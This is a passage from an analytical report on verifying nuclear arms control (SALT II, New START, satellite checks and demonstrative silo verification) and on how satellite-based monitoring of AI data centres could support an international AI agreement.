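The IAEA has a routine for turning public information into questions that a state must answer. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency's safeguards department compares what states declare about their nuclear material and activities with the data inspectors collect and with other information, including open sources and what governments tell the agency about one another. The agency reaches a conclusion about each state roughly once a year.

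Software called the Open Source Information System searches the web for keywords about nuclear technology and twice a day adds new items, including news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts. It tags each item with the country, facility, author and stage of the nuclear fuel cycle, and uses AI to predict how relevant the item is. An analyst responsible for that country then confirms or discards the item and corrects the tags, which takes between five minutes and an hour a day. The tags do not show whether several articles rely on the same original source, such as an exile group, so the analyst must check this.

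Krawec proposes a public database for AI, similar to the IAEA's system, that researchers could build without permission from any state or company. It would help people trace where a claim came from. But the IAEA's system is useful largely because the agency can compare its entries with confidential declarations and inspection results, which the researchers running a public AI database would not have.

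Inspectors also receive secret intelligence from governments. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that intelligence agencies and international inspectorates have complementary strengths. An inspectorate can visit sites because states see it as legitimate, while intelligence agencies are more flexible and better at finding the first signs of secret work. Arms control agreements generally allow governments to share intelligence with inspectors, and governments seem to have done so more often during the investigation of Iran.

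Sharing intelligence with inspectorates is controversial, and Acton thinks it creates risks for both governments and inspectorates. A government may expose its sources, and an inspectorate that follows tips from a state's rivals may appear to be working for them. The CIA's use of inspection teams in Iraq gave other countries grounds for that suspicion. Acton still considers sharing critical to effective verification and wants more of it. Public findings avoid part of the problem, because inspectors can show the accused state the same picture that everyone else has seen.

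Publicity can make disputes harder to resolve, though. Inspectors find many small discrepancies, and the IAEA handles them confidentially because it needs the state's cooperation to resolve them. The United States and the Soviet Union also kept such matters confidential in the Standing Consultative Commission, the body that dealt with disputes under the SALT agreements. Public accusations are "the least promising avenue" for resolving such problems, according to SIPRI's *Verification*. When a private analyst publishes first, the two governments may be defending public positions before their experts have met.

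### Why a count from the owner is different

When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty on 18 June 1979, they also signed a memorandum listing how many strategic weapons each had. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces the text (FAS, 1979). The agreed figures were for 1 November 1978, and each side also declared its own forces on the day of signing.

| | US, November 1978 | USSR, November 1978 | USSR, June 1979 |
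|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers of intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,398 | 1,398 |
| – of these, for missiles with several warheads | 550 | 576 | 608 |
| Launchers of submarine missiles | 656 | 950 | 950 |
| – of these, for missiles with several warheads | 496 | 128 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 | 156 |
| Total launchers and bombers | 2,284 | 2,504 | 2,504 |

The Soviet figures were meant to make sure that both sides applied the treaty in the same way. The United States had its own estimates and, according to the history of the treaty on the FAS site, neither required the Soviet figures for verification nor relied on them.

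The treaty would have allowed each side 2,400 launchers and bombers at first, and 2,250 from the end of 1981. By signing a statement that it had 2,504, the Soviet Union accepted that it would have to give up 104 to meet the first ceiling and 254 to meet the second. An American estimate of 2,504 could have been just as accurate, but the Soviet Union could have disputed it whenever cuts were due. The signed figure also showed which weapons the Soviet Union thought the treaty covered. If it had differed from the American estimate, the negotiators would have known to resolve a miscount, a lie or a disagreement about definitions before the limits took effect.

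Only the country that owned the weapons could clear up some ambiguities. At two missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, the Soviet Union had put SS-11 missiles into launchers built for the SS-19, which could carry several warheads. The Americans wanted to count every launcher of that type as if it held a multiple-warhead missile, and their delegation asked detailed questions about the two fields. Iklé told Secretary of State Kissinger in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)* that the answers were the first indication that the problem was confined to those fields. The Soviet delegation had also accepted the American rule for launchers elsewhere.

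The exchange left out some important data. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a paper in the CIA's archives by a critic of the treaty, objected that the two sides had no agreed data on the SS-19's launch weight or its throw-weight, the load it could carry. American intelligence had needed about two years after the first reported flight test to estimate the missile's size with confidence. Two governments can therefore agree on the number of launchers and still lack agreed data on the missiles inside them.

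SALT II never entered into force, despite the agreed count. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to delay considering it, although both countries said they would observe the limits. The START treaty of 1991 went further by adding inspections to check the declared figures. Its data memorandum set out the forces each side had on 1 September 1990, and FAS describes the "baseline inspections" that would help verify an updated version. The parties then exchanged new data every six months, as the Luxembourg Forum's *Salutary Effect of Openness* explains, and sent 152 types of notices about changes in between.

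The American estimates still mattered in 1979 because they made a false Soviet declaration risky. Public estimates could give governments without good satellites a similar check on the owner's count, but the owner would still have to provide that count.

### Why a rival may reject an accurate finding

A state may see open-source monitoring as unfair because some countries reveal much more than others. In the 1980s Soviet analysts could follow American forces through congressional hearings, Pentagon reports and magazines such as *Aviation Week*. Shearer, an American Air Force colonel, wrote in *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control* (1985) that Moscow's lack of interest in strong reciprocal verification was understandable. Moscow already had much of the information it needed. The United States faced a closed society and also needed evidence it could publish to convince the Senate and the public.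 Satellites have narrowed this gap because they can photograph any country, but it remains for sources such as court records, tenders and local newspapers.

Rivals also have reason to ask who does the analysis. PIR Center, a Russian research institute that works on nuclear issues, reviewed a 2025 manual by its researcher Sergei Semenov in *Open Sources*. The review acknowledges that foreign experts dominate open-source work on arms control and warns that Russia could fall into an "information trap" by relying on them, however good their work. It also accuses Western analysts of sometimes exaggerating for political reasons and calls for Russia to train its own specialists. This is one institute's opinion, not official policy. But the institute objects more to dependence on foreigners than to the method, so Moscow might accept a Western finding more readily if Russian analysts repeated it.

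The same review claims that open-source research helped Israel learn the habits of the Iranian nuclear scientists it targeted in June 2025. A government that believes this will see outside researchers as part of an enemy's targeting effort. JASON had already warned that a state might treat citizens who collect such data as spies. It also suggested that US agencies could copy public mapping sites and add confidential information, to benefit from outside analysis "without revealing US interest in it". That would give rivals a reason to distrust the public sites.

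Image companies face a similar suspicion. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, is a major customer of American image companies, and Podvig and Eveleth note that such arrangements may give a government some control over what the companies release. They expect this control to weaken as more countries launch commercial satellites. Governments can close other sources too. According to FAS, the CIA ended public access to its Open Source Center in 2013, although generations of outside analysts had depended on foreign media reports from the center and its predecessor. When a supplier cuts off access, neither the original analyst nor anyone checking the work can repeat a finding based on that source.

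Even undisputed evidence may not matter much if two governments get on well. The Rush-Bagot agreement has limited warships on the Great Lakes since 1818. The United States and Canada have both violated it repeatedly, sometimes in ways that were militarily significant at the time, yet it had lasted more than 165 years when SIPRI described it. Much less blatant Soviet violations caused bitter disputes. SIPRI concludes that how significant a violation seems depends more on the political atmosphere than on anything else. A state on bad terms with its accuser can expect any admission to be used against it, so it has good reason to deny or ignore an accurate finding.

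### What a rival could accept

Governments are most likely to accept a finding about something they can both define and count in the same way, such as launchers. Claims about a weapon's purpose are easier to dispute. The analyst should publish the location, date, reasoning, margin of error and any other plausible explanation, so that the rival can repeat the work with its own satellites or with images from a supplier it trusts. Agreement from an analyst in the rival's country, or in a neutral one, would be more convincing than agreement from another institute in Washington.

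Counting both sides by the same method would also help. The SALT II memorandum listed American and Soviet forces side by side under the same headings, whereas a report on Chinese silos alone looks like an accusation. Analysts can call what they see a "possible" violation and leave the judgment to governments. SIPRI recommends a presumption of innocence because possible violations are far more common than real ones. Officials could then discuss the public evidence in private, where the monitored country can correct a mistake without appearing to give in.

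Independent analysts cannot give a government a reason to confirm their count of its weapons. The Soviet Union declared 2,504 launchers and bombers as part of a treaty that would also have limited American forces.

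## Can states verify commitments without a treaty?

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that Russia promised to keep to these limits as long as the United States did. No inspector can now check that promise, but researchers have proposed two ways to verify such promises without inspectors. Rivals could agree to make their weapons visible to each other's satellites, or a state could prove its compliance to the public on its own.

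### What New START supplied

Under New START, each side gave the other detailed figures on its forces twice a year and notified the other whenever a missile changed base or status, or a new launcher left the factory. Inspectors therefore had specific claims to check. At a missile base, they chose one missile, and the host showed them its re-entry vehicles, the cones that hold the warheads, under a cover. The inspectors counted the bumps in the cover and compared the number with the host's declaration.

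The inspections had gaps. Morić and Korda (2025) report in *Inspections without Inspectors* that the host did not have to lock down the base until an hour after a visit was announced. Russia could often drive mobile launchers out in that time. Each inspection also covered the warheads on only one missile, so it could not confirm the national total.

American intelligence could apparently rule out a large Russian violation of New START's warhead limit, but not a small one. Inspections had already stopped when Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the United States then withheld its own data and notices. Both governments said they would keep to the limits, but in January 2025 the State Department could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2024. It had high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limit by much, but thought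 Russia might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year.

In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. President Trump said this "sounds like a good idea to me" but, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, apparently did not respond before the deadline. The State Department later rejected the offer and called New START a "bad deal". Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. After the six months, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

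Little had changed by December. Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026) reports that in November Russia and its military allies still regretted the failure of Putin's offer. Later that month, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Washington wants China in the next agreement, but China refuses three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller.

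### What outside estimates have replaced

Outside researchers still publish detailed estimates of Russia's forces. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia had about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads in March 2026: 892 on land-based missiles, 704 on submarines and 200 at bomber bases. Russia's last official figure, for September 2022, was 1,549.

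New START counted each bomber as one warhead, while Kristensen and colleagues count the weapons stored at bomber bases, so the difference does not show that Russia has added warheads. Counting Russia's roughly 54 operational bombers by the treaty's rule reduces their figure to about 1,650. That is still about 100 over the limit of 1,550, yet they judge that Russia appears to remain below it. Their estimate is too rough to determine compliance when the margin is only 100 warheads.

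The estimate also depends partly on the limit that someone might want to check. Satellites cannot show how many warheads are inside a closed missile. In the notes to their table *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), Kristensen and colleagues assume five warheads on each SS-18 missile, which can carry ten, and four instead of six on each Bulava submarine missile, because Russia had to meet the New START limit. These assumptions lower the count by 424 warheads. Because the estimate assumes that Russia complied with the limit, it cannot be used as evidence of compliance.

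Official disclosures also shape public estimates. In March 2026, US Strategic Command said Russia had about 4,600 warheads, the first such American figure in more than thirty years. Kristensen and colleagues raised their estimate of Russia's shorter-range weapons to fit that figure. They warn that governments and private researchers can end up citing each other's numbers without readers noticing.

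Outsiders are better at verifying construction. In December 2025 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that the last Yars missile had been loaded into its silo in the Kaluga region, completing the work there. But satellite images from March 2026 showed that work on two of the silos had not begun.

Commercial images can therefore replace much of what New START revealed about silos, submarines and bombers, but not the declared number of warheads on each missile or the right to count them. This matters because Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 per cent without building any more launchers. Arming the bombers would take hours or days, fully loading the submarines could take months, and changing the land-based missiles could take years. Kristensen and colleagues expect confidence in their estimates to fall until a new agreement brings back data exchanges.

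### Helping satellites see

National technical means require only that a state not interfere with the other side's satellites. Morić and Korda want the state to also arrange its weapons so that those satellites can count them, an approach they call "cooperative technical means".

| What the satellites check | What the watched state does | What analysts do | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
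| Whether a silo or submarine tube holds a missile | Opens it at a time the other side chooses | Look inside with a high-resolution camera | Commercial images may be too blurred to tell |
| Which bombers and mobile launchers are at a base | Paints a code on each one | Find and count them by radar, then read the codes with a camera | Some launchers may be out on patrol |
| How many warheads a missile carries | Uncovers its re-entry vehicles as a satellite passes | Count them | A decoy can look like a warhead |
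| Whether warheads have left storage | Lays reflectors, chains or compacted sand on the access roads | Compare radar images for signs of traffic | A few warheads could still slip out |

The storage check uses radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud. They record the phase of the returning signal, which depends on the exact distance to the ground. The phase from two passes matches closely if the ground is undisturbed, but poorly where a truck has driven across it. Analysts used this method to find the tracks of military vehicles near Yelnya, in Russia, before the invasion of Ukraine.

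Satellite orbits are predictable, so a state could try to load a missile into a silo between passes. One American study estimated that loading an SS-18 takes about twelve hours, so satellites would have to return more often than that. Morić and Korda cite simulations suggesting that commercial satellites can already do this.

Checking whether an open silo holds a missile is harder. The best commercial cameras discussed have a resolution of about 30 centimetres, and it is unknown whether that is enough to tell reliably. In one image of a submarine with its hatches open, the round shapes inside could be missile canisters or water seals. Government satellites capture more detail, and the watched state could help by lighting the silo or painting the missile a bright colour.

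This scheme would do without inspectors, but it would still need an agreement. The two governments would have to settle the limits, exchange data, notify each other of changes, promise not to interfere with satellites and set up a body to discuss problems. The agreement could be political, so that no parliament would have to ratify it. It would still be an open deal, because the side being watched would open its silos and uncover its warheads.

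Remote monitoring should be safer for the inspected state than on-site inspection, because a camera hundreds of kilometres away cannot overhear a conversation or measure a warhead closely. When Putin suspended New START, he accused the United States of trying to get to Russia's nuclear facilities, and remote checks would partly answer that complaint. Other countries' satellites could also photograph a missile uncovered for inspection, so Morić and Korda suggest keeping the viewing time short and the arrangements secret.

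They are less consistent about how well it would work. In one passage they say the scheme could provide the same transparency as New START, but elsewhere they expect it to start with a lower chance of detecting cheating and approach New START's standard only over time. Their main evidence is the State Department's confidence that Russia had made no large breach in 2024. But that judgment drew on secret American intelligence, and there was no known large breach to detect.

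### Proving that a silo is empty

A state can use demonstrative verification without a partner. In *Verification Without a Treaty*, Patton and Podvig imagine a state with 300 missile silos that promises to keep missiles in no more than 100 of them. China might find this approach useful, since outside experts in 2025 thought it had loaded only about 30 of some 350 new silos.

The state publishes its promise, the procedure it will follow, and a list of all 300 silos with their coordinates. It then makes a secret list of the 200 empty ones. To commit to this list without revealing it, the state adds a long random number to each entry and publishes a hash of the result. A hash is a code that a standard formula computes from a text. Nobody can work back from the code to the text, but anyone who has the text can recompute the code, so the state cannot swap in a different silo later without being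 caught.

Every six months, on a date fixed in advance, the state publicly shows one silo. The day before, a public source of random numbers picks two entries from the list. Patton and Podvig suggest a service run by the University of Chile, which uses data on earthquakes and Santiago's public transport. In their example, it picks entries 138 and 142. The state reveals both, and anyone can check them against the published hashes. The random number then selects entry 138, a silo called D-96, for the demonstration.

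The state opens the silo the next day. Satellites may not be able to see to the bottom, but leaving the door open long enough may be convincing, because missiles and warheads need a controlled environment. The state could instead stream live video that starts at a recognisable garrison and follows the crew to the silo, where they would paint a pattern on the ground. A satellite could photograph the pattern up to a week or more later to confirm the location, but this would not by itself expose a convincing fake of the silo's interior.

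### How much would random checks reveal?

Suppose a state declares 100 silos empty but 10 of them hold missiles. If observers check 10 silos at random, the chance that they miss every missile is

(90/100) × (89/99) × … × (81/91) ≈ 0.33

so they find at least one with a probability of about 0.67. The table gives the chance for other cases.

| Loaded silos among 100 declared empty | 1 check | 10 checks | 20 checks |
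|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.98 | More than 0.99 |

Random checks are good at finding large violations but often miss small ones. In the harder of the earlier bargaining examples, the watcher needed a detection probability of 0.72. If silo checks were its only evidence, it would need to check 12 of the 100 silos to have at least that chance of catching a state that had loaded 10 of them.

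Patton and Podvig propose far fewer checks. In their scenario, a state that secretly kept 150 missiles loaded might include 50 loaded silos among the 200 it declared empty. Each demonstration would then have a one-in-four chance of selecting a loaded silo. With two demonstrations a year, the chance of selecting at least one would be 44 per cent after one year and 94 per cent after five. The state would presumably refuse to open the silo, but the refusal would itself be suspicious.

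A cheating state could avoid this problem by listing 50 of its 150 empty silos twice, with different random numbers. Every draw would then pick an empty silo. Patton and Podvig draw two entries to guard against duplicates, but both would belong to the same silo only about once in 400 draws. Opening more entries over the years would reveal the duplicates if the list stayed the same, but the state may replace the list whenever it likes. The procedure would need a way to prove that all 200 entries name different silos without revealing them, which is possible in principle with more advanced cryptography.

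Two other details need work. A day's notice may be too long. Patton and Podvig say it guarantees that the state cannot remove a missile from the chosen silo, but they estimate that removing the warheads and then the missile would take at least several hours for each step, so a crew might finish in a day. Satellites would have to watch the silo from the moment of the draw, or the notice would have to be shorter. The example also shortens each hash to eight characters. A computer can quickly find entries for two different silos with matching shortened hashes, which would let the state choose later which entry to reveal. Publishing the full 64-character hash would prevent this.

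Patton and Podvig think keeping 150 missiles deployed would be hard to hide anyway. A state that emptied the extra 50 silos before each demonstration and refilled them afterwards would need 100 loading and unloading operations every six months. A state using duplicates could leave the missiles where they were, so outsiders would have to notice the original loading.

The procedure also does not cover mobile missiles or undeclared silos, and in 2025 it was still a proposal. Patton and Podvig suggested trying it first on one of the 50 American silos that had no missile, or on a training silo or a disused launch site. A trial could show whether the cameras and cryptography work, but not whether a rival would accept the result.

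### Promises without any checks

In 1991 and 1992, Washington and Moscow made parallel promises, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, to cut back their shorter-range nuclear weapons. Each promised to take nuclear weapons off its surface ships. The initiatives were not a treaty and had no provisions for transparency or verification.

Patton and Podvig say with certainty that the United States kept its promise about surface ships, because outsiders can follow American military planning and purchases in public documents. They think Russia probably did too, but are much less confident because its planning is more secret. Russia could therefore check American compliance more easily than the United States could check Russia's.

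The initiatives show that states can promise restraint, and sometimes keep to it, without first agreeing on verification. But they set no baseline against which to check later estimates. More than thirty years later, the American estimate of Russia's shorter-range warheads was still as broad as 1,000 to 2,000.

The new proposals would have helped with only part of this. Russia says it keeps its shorter-range warheads in central storage, so barriers in front of the bunkers could help show that none had left. Satellite images could not show whether a warhead was still inside a ship. Even a willing government may struggle to prove that it is keeping such a promise. In January 2019 Russia displayed the 9M729 missile to foreign military attachés, but this could not settle the dispute over the missile's range.

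### A step towards a treaty, or a substitute for one?

Patton and Podvig say that demonstrative verification cannot replace treaty verification but may help "pave the way" to new agreements. Morić and Korda similarly hope that satellite checks will build enough trust for inspectors to return. Their best precedent is the move from satellite checks in the 1970s to inspectors in the 1980s, but Soviet policy had changed in between.

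The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives suggest the opposite. Successive American administrations wanted a treaty covering shorter-range weapons, but New START left them out and no later treaty has limited them. This outcome alone doesn't show whether the unilateral promises made a treaty seem less urgent, or whether a treaty was impossible anyway because Russia had many more of these weapons and little reason to give up its advantage.

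A weaker arrangement could become permanent. A government that dislikes inspectors could open a silo twice a year and insist that this was enough. It could also stop whenever the demonstrations became inconvenient, because it would have no legal obligation to continue. Meanwhile, its rivals might lose the people who know how to run inspections. The Federation of American Scientists says American funding cuts have already reduced the capacity to carry out a follow-on agreement, though it does not blame outside monitoring for the cuts.

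The worry that public demonstrations of compliance could displace inspections or derail talks matters most when a stronger agreement is close. In December 2026, no inspections or talks were under way. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) proposes that the five main nuclear powers freeze the size of their forces to create better conditions for talks. Public demonstrations could make such a freeze easier to believe, and the current alternative is a promise with no checks.

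A period of improved relations would give the best evidence of whether the demonstrations were preparing for a treaty or had become a substitute for one. If they were preparing for a treaty, negotiators would likely reuse the procedures already tested and ask for access to stored warheads, and governments would keep inspectors trained in the meantime. If they had become a substitute, relations could improve without either side asking for more access, and officials would cite the open silos when refusing inspectors.

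The years after 2023 offer only a limited test. Russia and the United States both said they were keeping to New START's limits without inspections or data exchanges, and no new agreement followed. But neither side was trying to prove its compliance in public. Washington said it objected to the deal itself and to China's absence, and did not argue that satellites had made a treaty unnecessary.

Putin has said that Russia will consider in 2027 whether to keep observing the limits. Patton and Podvig suggest publishing the old twice-yearly totals again as a simple first step. They think this would be fairly strong evidence that a state meant to stay within the limits, and Russia could do it without waiting for the United States.

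## How much of an AI agreement could outside monitoring support?

The treaties that relied on satellites limited things an analyst can count from above, such as silos and submarines. An AI agreement would be about computing, which happens indoors. Outsiders can see the data centres where companies train their models and estimate how much computing those buildings could do, but they can't see what the computers are doing. How much they could contribute therefore depends on what the parties promise.

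### From cooling fans to computing capacity

AI chips give off so much heat that most large AI data centres have cooling equipment outside, on the roof or beside the building. They also have rows of backup generators and a substation that connects them to the grid. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that publishes a database of large AI data centres, uses these three features to tell a data centre from a warehouse or a factory, according to its *Methodology*.

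Its analysts usually hear of a site from the news, a company or another database, and then look for it in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana. Once they have a sharp image, they identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and fans, and use manufacturers' specifications to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. They then calculate:

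IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computers, and the overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit listed a water flow that corresponds to about 212 MW.

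The number of chips follows from the power:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overheads for servers and networking)

Outsiders rarely know which chips a building contains, so Epoch AI usually infers the type from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. It reports the building's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a common AI chip) that would have the same capacity.

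Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. Where the analysts had another figure for comparison, their estimates were 77 to 118 per cent of it. These comparisons may overstate the method's accuracy, because the analysts had already adjusted the model to fit those figures. They think 80 per cent of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one type of cooler for another can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, this mistake produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too high for a building of that size.

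### How much of the world's computing is on the map?

Epoch AI's database began in November 2025 with 13 American sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that it then covered about 15 per cent of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide. By 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46 per cent, though the true share could be between 30 and 79 per cent. The database lists 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power, most of it in the United States.

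The total behind these percentages comes from estimates of chip sales, so outsiders know roughly how many AI chips exist. They have found the buildings that house about half of them. Many of the rest may be in sites below 100 MW, which rarely make the news. Some large buildings are also hard to assess from outside. A standard Amazon data centre has no obvious external fans but can hold tens of thousands of chips. Even when analysts know a building well, they may not know who uses it, because AI companies often rent computing under secret contracts.

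A state that wanted to cheat would choose the kind of site that analysts tend to miss, so coverage of 46 per cent does not mean that outsiders have a 46 per cent chance of catching it.

China is the largest gap in outside monitoring. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of the country's data centre capacity differ by a factor of fifteen. Their company, SemiAnalysis, says it tracks more than 1,000 Chinese facilities with a combined capacity of over 24 GW, including many that do not specialise in AI. But it sells this data, so rivals and other researchers cannot easily check it. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, occupies about a fifth of China's capacity. It is a private company, so it does not file the public accounts that help analysts follow American firms. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes one of China's largest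 AI sites, with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents, but identifies the chips' owner only as "possibly" ByteDance.

The best-documented Chinese site is chip maker Huawei's complex at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, found three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone had so few cooling towers that its buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Across the other two, four buildings looked complete. The researchers judged that three of these were running, because moving fans had left coloured streaks in the images. At one building they also saw what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower.

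Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate depends on written sources as well as images. The cooling equipment on the four buildings could support 286 MW, but Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* credits them with only 216 MW, because a report said about 76 per cent of the area's server racks were in use. A local government notice helped Epoch AI predict when the fourth building would open. If Chinese officials stopped publishing such details, the range would be wider.

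### Two companies' claims

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares public statements about two data centres with satellite images. In October 2024, the company Khazna announced a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and said construction had begun. A free satellite image from the day before showed disturbed ground and the outline of the site, so the claim about construction was accurate.

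On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and work on them was still visible on 28 May and 10 June. What looked like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its schedule slipped too. It had first promised to open the site by September 2025 and later said the initial phase would be ready in December 2026.

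The Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI. In 2024 the local utility marked two substations on a satellite image and gave their capacities as 8 MW and 150 MW. A third substation later appeared that was about as large as the 150 MW one, so an analyst could infer that it would supply a similar amount of power. The utility confirmed this in May 2025. Estimates based on the cooling equipment were much less precise, ranging from about 200 to 500 MW against a published figure of 300 MW.

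Colossus also had gas turbines. xAI's permits covered 15, but photographs taken from a plane in the spring of 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12. This is the clearest case of outsiders catching an AI company breaching a limit and getting it to comply. But a permit had already set the limit, and local residents could complain to their government. The plane could also fly over Memphis without causing a diplomatic incident, though satellite images could have shown the turbines too.

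The Federation reports that in late 2024 researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz doubted that satellite images could do much to track the spread of computing power, arguing that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. The Federation agrees that no satellite can see a chip indoors, but replies that images can verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. The Federation's study is not an independent test of that method, because its author had also worked on the Epoch AI database.

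Heim and Pilz's doubts about chip types still hold. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes a Chinese site with 169 MW of IT power, almost the same as the 170 MW now in use at Horinger. But Zhangbei's estimated computing capacity is 32,000 H100-equivalents, against Horinger's 81,000, mainly because the analysts think the two sites contain different chips. Heim and Pilz's doubts about power now look weaker, since outsiders can usually estimate it to within a factor of 1.4.

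### Declaring large sites

AI agreements could contain at least five kinds of promise, and outside monitoring would help much more with some than with others.

| Promise | What outsiders can show | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declare large sites | A big site that is missing from the list | Small sites and buildings with unusual cooling |
| Cap the number or power of large sites | New construction and approximate power | Small overruns |
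| Declare large training runs | Which sites could carry one out | Whether one is under way |
| Cap training compute | The most that a known site could do | What it actually did, and runs split between sites |
| Restrict what models may do | How a released model behaves | Anything about an unreleased one |

A state that declared all its AI data centres above, say, 100 MW would be giving its rival information, so this would be an open deal, but it would reveal few secrets because anyone can already buy pictures of the buildings. Outsiders could compare the declaration with their own list and ask about anything missing. Near the threshold, they often could not tell whether a site should have been declared. If a state left out a building because it used only 95 MW, an outside estimate of 120 MW would not prove that the building was over the limit.

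The declaration would be more useful if it included the number and type of chips, because other governments could compare these with sales. By the end of March 2026 Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips, and Horinger had used about 11 per cent of them by August. If China's declared sites together accounted for only half the chips, its negotiators would have to explain where the rest were. Nuclear inspectors account for uranium in a similar way, but the chip sales figures are estimates. Inspectors would have to visit a building to confirm how many chips it contained.

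A list of sites in China would also leave out much of the computing that Chinese companies use. Everlyn and colleagues report that these companies rent hundreds of thousands of chips from Western cloud providers and lease data centres abroad. The parties would have to decide whether to count computing by location or by user, and satellites are much better at showing location.

### Capping the number or power of large sites

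A cap on large data centres is the closest AI equivalent of SALT I's limit on missile launchers. The buildings are hard to hide, and construction gives some warning. The Federation puts the usual time from planning to opening at 18 to 30 months, although SemiAnalysis says Chinese builders routinely finish a 100 MW site in less than a year. Analysts can follow the clearing of land, the foundations, the steel frame, the roof and finally the cooling.

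The parties would have to tolerate small breaches, because outsiders could not reliably detect them. Suppose a treaty limited each site to 200 MW. If 80 per cent of estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and errors are as likely in either direction, outsiders would need an estimate of 280 MW to be 90 per cent sure that a site was over the limit. A cap on a country's total power would be easier to check, because some of the errors for individual sites would cancel out. For ten sites of equal size, the factor of 1.4 falls to about 1.11 if the errors are independent, but only to about 1.21 if the correlation between any two errors is 0.25. Some correlation is likely when analysts use the same cooling model for every site.

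A closed deal therefore seems plausible if the limit is generous and applies only to large sites. The United States and China could check compliance with their own satellites, and other countries could use the public estimates to judge whether the deal was working.

The harder problem is finding a limit that both sides would accept. The best American sites get much more computing from each megawatt, because US export controls keep China from buying the most efficient chips. By Epoch AI's figures, the Stargate site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, has about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and China's Horinger site has about 480. Equal power limits could leave the United States with about 2.6 times as much computing. A power limit would also become weaker as chips improved. A limit on computing would treat the two countries more equally, but the parties would have to know which chips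 each site contains to check it.

### Declaring training runs

Daley considers a promise that goes further, in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing and carry it out only under monitoring. Neither would have to stop training, but each would get warning of the other's plans, which could be worth having if neither expected a small lead to last. A side that thought a lead would be decisive would have little reason to warn its rival.

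Outsiders could list the sites large enough for such a run and say whether they seemed to be operating. Heat may become a better sign of activity than moving fans. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a 3.5-metre-resolution image from the British company SatVu that shows where heat escapes from a Bitcoin-mining centre in Texas. SatVu launched its second thermal satellite in March 2026. But heat would not show whether a data centre was training a new model, because answering customers' questions makes it just as hot.

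The available images are also too infrequent. Epoch AI's record of Horinger lists no observation between 11 June 2025 and 5 March 2026, and a company could start and finish a large training run in that time. More funding could shorten such gaps, but images of a site's exterior would still not show what the chips were calculating.

A closed deal on training runs is therefore unlikely if it depends on anything like open-source monitoring. Governments might learn of a run from spies or intercepted messages, but each would have to be confident of detecting every run. Otherwise, they would need access to records or hardware. There are at least six largely independent ways to get such evidence. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Engineers have yet to build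 or thoroughly test much of the technology.

The chip-based methods would work only on chips the monitors knew about. Satellite images and sales figures could help find the others. In this kind of agreement, outside monitoring would mainly make it harder to run a secret data centre alongside the monitored ones.

### Capping training compute

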